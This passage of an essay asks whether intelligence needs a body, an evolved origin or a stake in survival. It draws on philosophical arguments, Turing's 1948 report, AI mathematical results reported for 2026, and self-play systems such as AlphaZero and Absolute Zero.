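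Davidson was concerned with an individual's past, but other philosophers, notably Ruth Millikan, apply a similar idea to the past of a species. When a small dark thing flies by, a frog's brain enters a certain state and its tongue shoots out. On Millikan's kind of theory, that brain state represents food because such states helped the frog's ancestors to eat. The theory has the advantage of explaining mistakes. A frog that snaps at a pellet has misrepresented it as food, even if the frog reacts to every pellet the same way. But Swampman has no ancestors and no past, so on this theory its brain states represent nothing.

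Many people find that hard to believe, and some philosophers reject the theories because of it. But even if the theories are right, Swampman would pass every exam that Davidson could have passed, because its brain works in exactly the same way. A history of selection would then be necessary for meaning but not for cognitive tasks. Swampman would have human-level general intelligence, as Hendrycks and colleagues define it, from the moment the lightning struck.

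AI systems are not much like Swampman, because their connection strengths come from training rather than chance. Training repeatedly strengthens whatever gives better results, which is also a kind of selection. Fred Dretske, who developed one of these theories, already held that what an individual learns can give its internal states meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière rely on the same idea when they count training alongside evolution as a source of reference.

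Someone who thinks evolution is necessary can still object that training may select for the wrong thing. A frog's brain states helped its ancestors catch real flies, whereas a model that only predicts text succeeds by getting the next word right, so its internal states might be about words rather than the world. This objection is weaker when training also rewards true answers or success at physical tasks, so its force depends on how the system was trained, not on whether it evolved.

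### Where the behaviour came from

Tim Maudlin thinks origins matter for a different reason, because they affect how we should judge evidence of intelligence. In the discussion on Daily Nous, he compares judging intelligence to judging fruit. In a grocery shop, a glance is normally enough to tell you that an apple grew on a tree. But if you knew that many people had spent a long time making imitation fruit, and that you might be holding a piece of it, a glance would no longer be enough. Engineers have likewise spent years building systems that produce human-sounding answers. Maudlin concludes that the same answers are better evidence of intelligence when they come from something that evolved than from something engineers built.

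Maudlin does not regard this as prejudice. He argues that we know intelligence first from our own case, and credit other people with it because we have good reason to think they produce their answers in a similar way. Another commenter asked whether a machine's performance alone could ever convince him that it was intelligent. Maudlin said no, and pointed again to his table of ready-made replies.

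Maudlin is right that a thing's origin is relevant evidence, and it should affect our judgement when we otherwise know only the thing's answers. But someone who doubts an apple is real can cut it open, and researchers can look inside a model, as Beckmann and colleagues did when they found a street map in one. We can also rule out that a real machine is a lookup table with a stored answer for every possible input. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10<sup>200</sup> strings of fifty words, and the visible universe has about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Maudlin considers the table's size irrelevant because he uses it to show that good answers and intelligence are different things. They are different concepts, but a machine that gives good answers to questions nobody has asked before must be working the answers out somehow.

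His argument also concerns whether a machine has the same thing we have when we think. Human-level general intelligence, as an ability, requires only that the machine can do the tasks, which we can test directly. Its origins still matter a little. When a person does well in a bar examination, we can assume many other abilities that people nearly always have, such as keeping track of a conversation or noticing that a chair is about to tip over. We cannot assume them in a machine that did not develop as people do, so we have to test it on far more things before we call its intelligence general.

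## Do today's AI systems settle the question?

In his 1948 report "Intelligent Machinery", the mathematician Alan Turing considered two ways to build a thinking machine. One was to take a whole person and replace each part with machinery, including cameras, microphones, wheels, mechanical hands and an electronic brain. To find things out for itself, the machine would have to roam the countryside, where Turing thought it would seriously endanger ordinary citizens. Even then it would have no contact with "food, sex, sport and many other things" that interest people.

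He thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but much too slow and impractical. He proposed instead to see what people could do with a brain that had no body, or at most sight, speech and hearing. He listed five fields that might suit it and considered how much contact with the outside world each would need.

| Field | Turing's opinion in 1948 | What has happened since |
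|---|---|---|
| Games such as chess and poker | Needs little contact with the world | Programs beat the world chess champion in 1997 and leading poker professionals in 2019 |
| Cryptography | Needs little contact, and might be the most rewarding field | AI had found new results by late 2026 |
| Translation | Needs rather more contact | Programs routinely translate everyday text |
| Mathematics | Needs rather more contact, so best to avoid branches that rely on diagrams | AI has solved several famous problems |
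| Learning languages | The most impressive field, but too dependent on senses and movement to be feasible | Chatbots converse fluently in dozens of languages |

Machines without bodies have done well in all five fields on Turing's list, so he chose them very well. His one mistake was about learning languages. He seems to have assumed that a machine would have to learn to talk much as a child does, and in 1948 nobody could have given it a large share of everything people had written. Developers later avoided the problem by using text from people who had already done the sensing and moving. The inheritance objection is about whether that counts as doing without a body.

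### What machines without bodies have done

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the hypothesis implies that a standard formula for estimating this number is off by no more than about 1.1 million. Many mathematicians considered it the most important unsolved problem in their field.

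The proof is 17 million lines long and is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers confirmed it within a day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two separate tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is the Riemann hypothesis, not just a similar statement. Several checking programs, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Two of these programs have been mathematically proved to be incapable of accepting a false proof.

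Comparing the theorem with the original hypothesis was important. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that about 38 of 290 machine-checked files OpenAI published in October did not state the theorem claimed in the accompanying paper.

Alpöge contributed ideas as well as asking the question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes his account. He thought of combining two ideas from a simpler problem and found the right setting in which to try this, but then "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who points out that AI's earlier successes might have been on problems that happened to suit it. That explanation is less plausible for the Riemann hypothesis, because people had named it in advance as a test.

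People contributed less to the next big result. On 2 December Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settled the invariant subspace problem. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), from Matemáticas y sus fronteras, explains that any linear transformation of a finite-dimensional space of complex numbers similarly keeps at least one line in place.

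The invariant subspace problem concerns a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional space in which one can still measure lengths and angles. The question is whether every linear transformation that stretches things by at most some fixed factor must map some closed subspace, other than the zero point and the whole space, into itself. Claude constructed a transformation that doesn't. Anthropic's researchers read the argument, confirmed it and improved the presentation. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an independent rebuild of the formal proof, which is under 4,000 lines long and which three separate checkers accepted.

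AI systems have also completed long projects with little help. In August 2026 a team of Claude agents spent 11 days writing a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a<sup>n</sup>* + *b<sup>n</sup>* = *c<sup>n</sup>* when *n* is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles first proved the theorem in 1995, in 129 pages, but nobody had put the whole proof into a form a computer could check. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) reports that the agents wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. People occasionally commented on priorities or offered encouragement, but the only mathematics they wrote was a one-line statement of the goal.

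Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) describes another project, one closer to ordinary software work. Claude spent just under four weeks improving more than 30 programs that scientists use to predict and design biological molecules, making them run about four times as fast on average.

To work for days on a project of this kind, a system has to divide up the work, notice what has failed and try something else. The agents did this without bodies, so a system does not need a body to *operate* at a very high level in mathematics and programming. This does not show that the same is true of everything people think about. Turing chose mathematics for a bodiless brain because he expected a body to matter less there than in most other fields, and work on prime numbers does not test whether a machine can tell that a bookcase will fall over.

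### Has general intelligence already arrived?

Nine months before the Riemann proof, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argued in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* that language models were already generally intelligent. They point out that we judge whether other people are generally intelligent by watching what they do and talking to them, without looking inside their heads, and that we don't expect anyone to be perfect or to know every subject. They argue that language models meet the same standard.

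According to Johnson, the four sort the evidence into tiers. The lowest requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. In a test at their own university in March 2025, people judged GPT-4.5 to be human 73% of the time, more often than they judged real people to be human. The expert tier requires gold-medal performance at academic olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent practical and creative reasoning. The superhuman tier requires revolutionary discoveries, which very few people make. The four thought that models had reached the first two tiers. The Riemann proof is now a good candidate for the third, at least in mathematics.

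Daniel Story, in a comment on Daily Nous, says the four change what they mean by intelligence partway through. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but then call the demand for a body an anthropocentric bias and appeal to their disembodied alien. Story replies that the alien might well be intelligent but would lack motor control, so it would not have *general* intelligence as they define it.

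Story is right about the shift, but the four could easily repair their argument. They could leave motor control off the list of cognitive tasks from the start, as Hendrycks and colleagues do, and drop the charge of bias. The argument would then show only that models can think at a human level about most things, and would no longer give a reason to reject a broader definition that includes bodily skills.

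The four also answer critics who say that children learn from far less data than models do. They write that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is just as good as one who took a single year. This is true of chess, but people at work often pick up unfamiliar skills from a few examples. Doing so is itself a cognitive task, so a machine that learned slowly would be worse at part of what the definition covers.

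In *AI and the human mind*, a letter that *Nature* also published in reply, Vannacci (2026) objects to comparing people and models by their outputs as if both were black boxes. We get our idea of intelligence from human minds, and because nobody fully understands how they work, we have no explanation other than intelligence for what people do. Vannacci thinks "statistical optimization of token prediction" is already a sufficient explanation for what language models do (a token is a word or part of one). Vannacci accepts that machines could in principle be generally intelligent, but thinks that establishing this would take evidence that a system's known mechanism could not fully account for its behaviour.

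No machine could meet that standard, because a program's code and stored numbers account for everything it does. People would fail it too if neuroscientists ever explained the brain completely. "It predicts the next token" is also true of a model that writes nonsense, so that description can't explain why another model proves theorems. Leon Bergen, one of the four, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Vannacci's point about asymmetry holds up better as a point about evidence, like Maudlin's about imitation fruit, than as a reason to deny that a machine is intelligent.

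*Turing cycles*, a blog post about the same article, criticizes the question itself. It describes human-level intelligence as "a complicated grab bag of abilities", so the answer may be yes in one sense and no in another. That description fits the AI systems of late 2026, which can prove famous theorems but still misjudge distances in a photograph. This view also suggests asking which particular abilities require a body, rather than expecting one answer for all of them.

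AI's uneven performance is a bigger problem for the claim that general intelligence has arrived. In "The missing quadrant in responses to AI" (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. A task is verifiable if people can reliably tell whether the result is right. The proof checker Lean rejects a faulty proof, and a clock shows whether a program has become faster, so developers can let a model make millions of attempts and reward the successful ones. They have no such test for a good history lecture or a sensible choice of career.

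The Riemann proof is an example of both. It passed every automatic check. But Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for people to read grew to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop". The mathematician Maksym Radziwiłł complained that the question in mathematics is why things are true, and that the proof "doesn't answer it at all". AI does not always fail at this, since the invariant subspace paper was only five pages long. But an explanation is much harder to check automatically than a proof.

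AI systems' judgement about the world can also go badly wrong. According to Mowshowitz, Claude once put the chance that an effort like Alpöge's would succeed within 40 days at 0.05%, and called anything above 0.5% badly miscalibrated. Claude had not considered that someone might be asking because the proof already existed. Human forecasters did little better, still expecting a proof in about 2035 a week before the announcement.

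The gap has no obvious connection to bodies, since explaining a proof takes no more physical contact with the world than finding one. It might have something to do with interests. A person writing a novel gets bored by a dull chapter and can fix it before anyone else reads it, whereas a model may have no comparable signal. But developers might also close much of the gap by finding better ways to grade open-ended work. They have had far more practice rewarding correct sums than good chapters, so it is too early to blame a lack of feelings.

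### Ghosts and libraries

Even if Chen and colleagues are right that language models are generally intelligent, someone who thinks intelligence needs a body, self-interest and an evolved origin can raise the inheritance objection. The models learned from text written by people who had all three, so perhaps they show only that this kind of intelligence can be copied.

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a version of this picture in his October 2025 essay "Animals vs Ghosts". Responding to Richard Sutton's view that machines should learn from their own experience, as animals do, he said that evolution gives animals a head start, much as Zador had argued in 2019. Machines have to get theirs from somewhere else, and today they get it from training on internet text, which Karpathy calls "our crappy evolution".

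In his view, this training produces a statistical distillation of what people have written down, which is more like a ghost than an animal. He does not conclude that ghosts are unintelligent. He suggests they may be to animals what aeroplanes are to birds, and that further training could make them more like animals.

A model receives far more information from people than an animal inherits from its ancestors through its genes. A training set of 15 trillion tokens, at about four letters each, contains some 60 terabytes of text, 80,000 times what the human genome can hold. The model retains only part of this, and people inherit culture as well as genes, but the comparison shows how much of what a model learns comes from people.

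Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans go further in "Large AI models are cultural and social technologies", which *Science* published in March 2025. They think it is a mistake to see these models as intelligent agents at all. They compare the models to writing, printing, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. The price of wheat, for example, sums up what thousands of farmers and bakers know about harvests and demand, although none of them knows it all. A language model similarly sums up vast amounts of writing. Gopnik has said elsewhere that asking whether such a model is intelligent is like asking whether a university library is.

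Gopnik, a developmental psychologist, also has experimental evidence. She, Eunice Yiu and Eliza Kosoy asked children, adults and language models how to draw a circle without a compass. The choices included a ruler, which people associate with drawing, and a teapot, which has a round base. Children and adults usually chose the teapot. The models of 2023 did so less often, which suggested that they were better at imitating than at inventing. But they were several generations behind the models of 2026, so the result is weak evidence about current models.

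A market can find a price that nobody knew, so new discoveries alone don't refute the comparison with markets. But a market would stop if all its traders left, whereas Claude's agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem for 11 days while people mostly watched. "Cultural technology" is a good description of how language models acquired their abilities, but a poor one of what the agents then did with them.

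### What nobody had written down

The inheritance objection could mean that a model only repeats what people have written. Some evidence supports this. The mathematician Terence Tao has tracked 32 AI solutions to problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and Novaknown reports that 14 of them were already in earlier papers. When OpenAI announced in 2026 that it had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, mathematicians in Spain replied that the method was theirs. RTVE's *El "juego de ecuaciones" que acercó a matemáticos españoles* (2026) reports that the company then corrected its announcement to acknowledge their contribution.

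Other results rule this version out. In July 2026 Alpöge used an earlier Claude model to disprove the Jacobian conjecture, a decades-old idea about which systems of polynomials can be reversed, as Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports. Quanta Magazine describes AI's discovery of a mathematical object that an influential 1996 paper had declared impossible. One mathematician said that without AI, "maybe we all would have died not knowing the answer." A system that only repeated its sources would have agreed with the 1996 paper that no such object could exist.

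The invariant subspace problem is a similar case. In the 1980s Per Enflo and Charles Read constructed transformations with no invariant subspace, but only in a broader class of spaces. In 2023 Enflo and Charles Neville each released a paper claiming that no such transformation exists in Hilbert space. Go Check Yourself notes that Claude's counterexample contradicts them both. Claude may have learned much from the earlier constructions, but it could not have copied the answer.

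The underlying ideas still came from people. Alpöge says the Riemann proof descends from Sergei Stepanov's argument about a related problem, and was astounded by how much existing mathematics it used. When Claude attempted the hypothesis in August, it failed but found a related result by building on earlier research. Anthropic presented this as a way to extend "the impact and reach of mathematicians' ideas".

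Human mathematicians depend on one another too. In his 1948 report, Turing wrote that "the isolated man does not develop any intellectual power". He thought people needed to spend about their first twenty years learning techniques from others, and that the search for new techniques was the work of the whole community. If depending on others disqualified a thinker, it would disqualify human mathematicians, including Turing.

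Unlike a language model, a student who learns mathematics from books also has a body, a stake in staying alive and an evolved brain. The model's success is therefore more informative than the student's about what a thinker must have, since it separates what culture provides from what the learner brings. A thinker that knows the literature evidently doesn't need a body to extend it. But the model's success doesn't show whether a literature could exist if nobody had ever had a body.

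A more careful version of the objection is only that machines like these could not have arisen without people. That is true of every language model so far, but it is a weak reason to expect machines to fall short of human level. The text already exists, so any need for evolved, embodied writers has been met, and engineers can copy the result as often as they like. The objection therefore doesn't support Stross's forecast that human-equivalent AI is unlikely.

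The models' reliance on human writing would matter more if they always needed new supplies of it. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported in *Nature* that when they trained a series of models, each partly or wholly on the output of the one before, the models gradually lost information about rare cases and then broke down. This suggests that a model trained on its own output would get steadily worse. But the researchers did not filter out the mistakes. If a program such as Lean can reject every faulty proof, a model can learn from the proofs that pass, without people having to write new ones.

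### Learning without human examples

AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in 2017, learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi from nothing but their rules. It used one neural network and improved it by playing against itself:

1. The network looks at a position and produces a probability *p* for each move, and an estimate *v* of who will win, from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win.
2. A search program uses these to explore what might happen next, and arrives at better probabilities, *π*.
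3. AlphaZero chooses its moves from *π* until the game ends with a result *z*.
4. Training then changes the network to reduce (*z* − *v*)<sup>2</sup> − Σ *π* log *p*, where the sum runs over the possible moves.

The first part of the formula is large if the network predicted the result badly, and the second is large if it gave low probabilities to the moves that the search preferred. The network therefore learns to predict without a search what it previously needed a search to find, and the next search starts with better estimates. After nine hours and 44 million games of chess against itself, AlphaZero beat Stockfish, one of the best chess programs of the time, by 155 wins to 6 in a thousand-game match, with the rest drawn. Researchers later extracted unfamiliar ideas from AlphaZero and taught them to four grandmasters, who then did better at finding the moves it would choose.

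AlphaZero had no body or evolutionary history and learned without studying human games, so superhuman skill does not have to be inherited. But people provided the rules and decided what counted as winning, and chess takes place entirely on 64 squares. Karpathy regards even Go as essentially a harder version of tic-tac-toe. There is no similarly complete set of rules for running a school or settling a divorce.

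In May 2025 Andrew Zhao and colleagues tried to extend the idea to reasoning more generally. In their system, Absolute Zero, a language model sets itself programming puzzles and then solves them. Each puzzle involves a short program, an input and an output. The model sees two of these and must work out the third. For example, it might have to predict what a program will print, or find an input that produces a given result. A computer then runs the program to check the answer.

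The model also gets a reward for setting good puzzles. If it solves a puzzle in a fraction *r* of its attempts, the reward is 1 − *r*, so a puzzle it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. A puzzle it never solves earns nothing. The model therefore gains most from puzzles that are difficult but possible, and it has to invent harder ones as it improves.

A fairly small model trained this way did better on average at mathematics and programming than similar models trained on tens of thousands of problems chosen by people. But only the later training used no human examples. Zhao and colleagues started with Qwen2.5, which had already been trained on about 18 trillion tokens, mostly from people. Their results show that a model can improve without more human examples, but they don't show that it could have reached the same level without any.

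Other researchers have replaced some of the earliest training text with material that has no human meaning. Michael Hu and colleagues (2025) first trained a billion-parameter model on strings of brackets in which every opening bracket had a matching closing one. The model then needed 33% less ordinary text to reach the same accuracy as it would have without the brackets. In "Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos" (2024), Shiyang Zhang and colleagues trained models to predict patterns made by rows of cells that switch on and off according to simple fixed rules. Models trained on the more complex patterns later did better at reasoning puzzles and at predicting chess moves than models trained on very simple ones.

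These experiments suggest that a learner can pick up some general habits, such as keeping track of several unfinished things at once, from data that nobody wrote. The benefits are modest, and because brackets contain no information about things like rain or money, the models still had to learn about those from people.

### A machine that learned nothing from people

To test the inheritance objection properly, researchers would have to build a general system without training it on anything people had made. They could provide a learning method, a computer and a world to explore, but no writing, photographs, recordings, demonstrations or human games. They would also have to choose rewards that didn't build in human knowledge, such as a reward for getting better at predicting what will happen next.

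Such a system would not know any human language, so researchers would have to test it first with puzzles that need no words. Once it had developed general abilities, they could let it learn a language from people, using no more than the hundred million or so words that a child might hear by early adolescence. If it had to read the whole internet before it could reason, it would be another ghost, because its reasoning would depend on what humans had already written.

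To test all three conditions, researchers would need eight versions of the system, one for each combination. Some would have a body, and others would explore only mathematics and programs. Some would lose everything they had learned if they failed to keep up a supply of energy, while others would have nothing at stake. Selection over many generations would shape the learning method in some, and engineers would design it in others.

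If the version with no body, no stake and no evolved design reached human level, that would show that none of the three is necessary for intelligence to arise or to operate. If only the versions with bodies succeeded, that would be strong evidence that a body is needed at the start, at least with the learning methods used. If every version failed, we would learn much less, because the cause might be a poor method or too little computing power.

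Nobody has come close to running this experiment at the necessary scale. XLand, a simulated playground that DeepMind described in 2021, is among the nearest attempts. Its agents learned from scratch by playing about 700,000 different games, and could then make reasonable attempts at new ones such as hide-and-seek, sometimes by trying things until something worked. In 2025 Danijar Hafner and colleagues reported in *Nature* that their program Dreamer had learned to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft, which takes a long series of steps including finding wood and making tools, without seeing any human play. But people designed both worlds, and the agents had simulated bodies, so neither experiment shows what a mind without a body could learn from scratch. None of these agents could do the ordinary desk work that language models do.

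An easier test would keep human text but limit it. Demis Hassabis has suggested training a model only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it could discover general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Success would show even more strongly than the 2026 results that a model can go beyond what it inherits, though the model would still have inherited physics up to 1911.

Most companies have little reason to attempt the full experiment, because human text is plentiful and gives a model a large head start. One exception is Ineffable Intelligence, which David Silver founded after leaving Google DeepMind, where he led the work on AlphaZero. The company aims to build a system that learns from its own experience instead of from human data.
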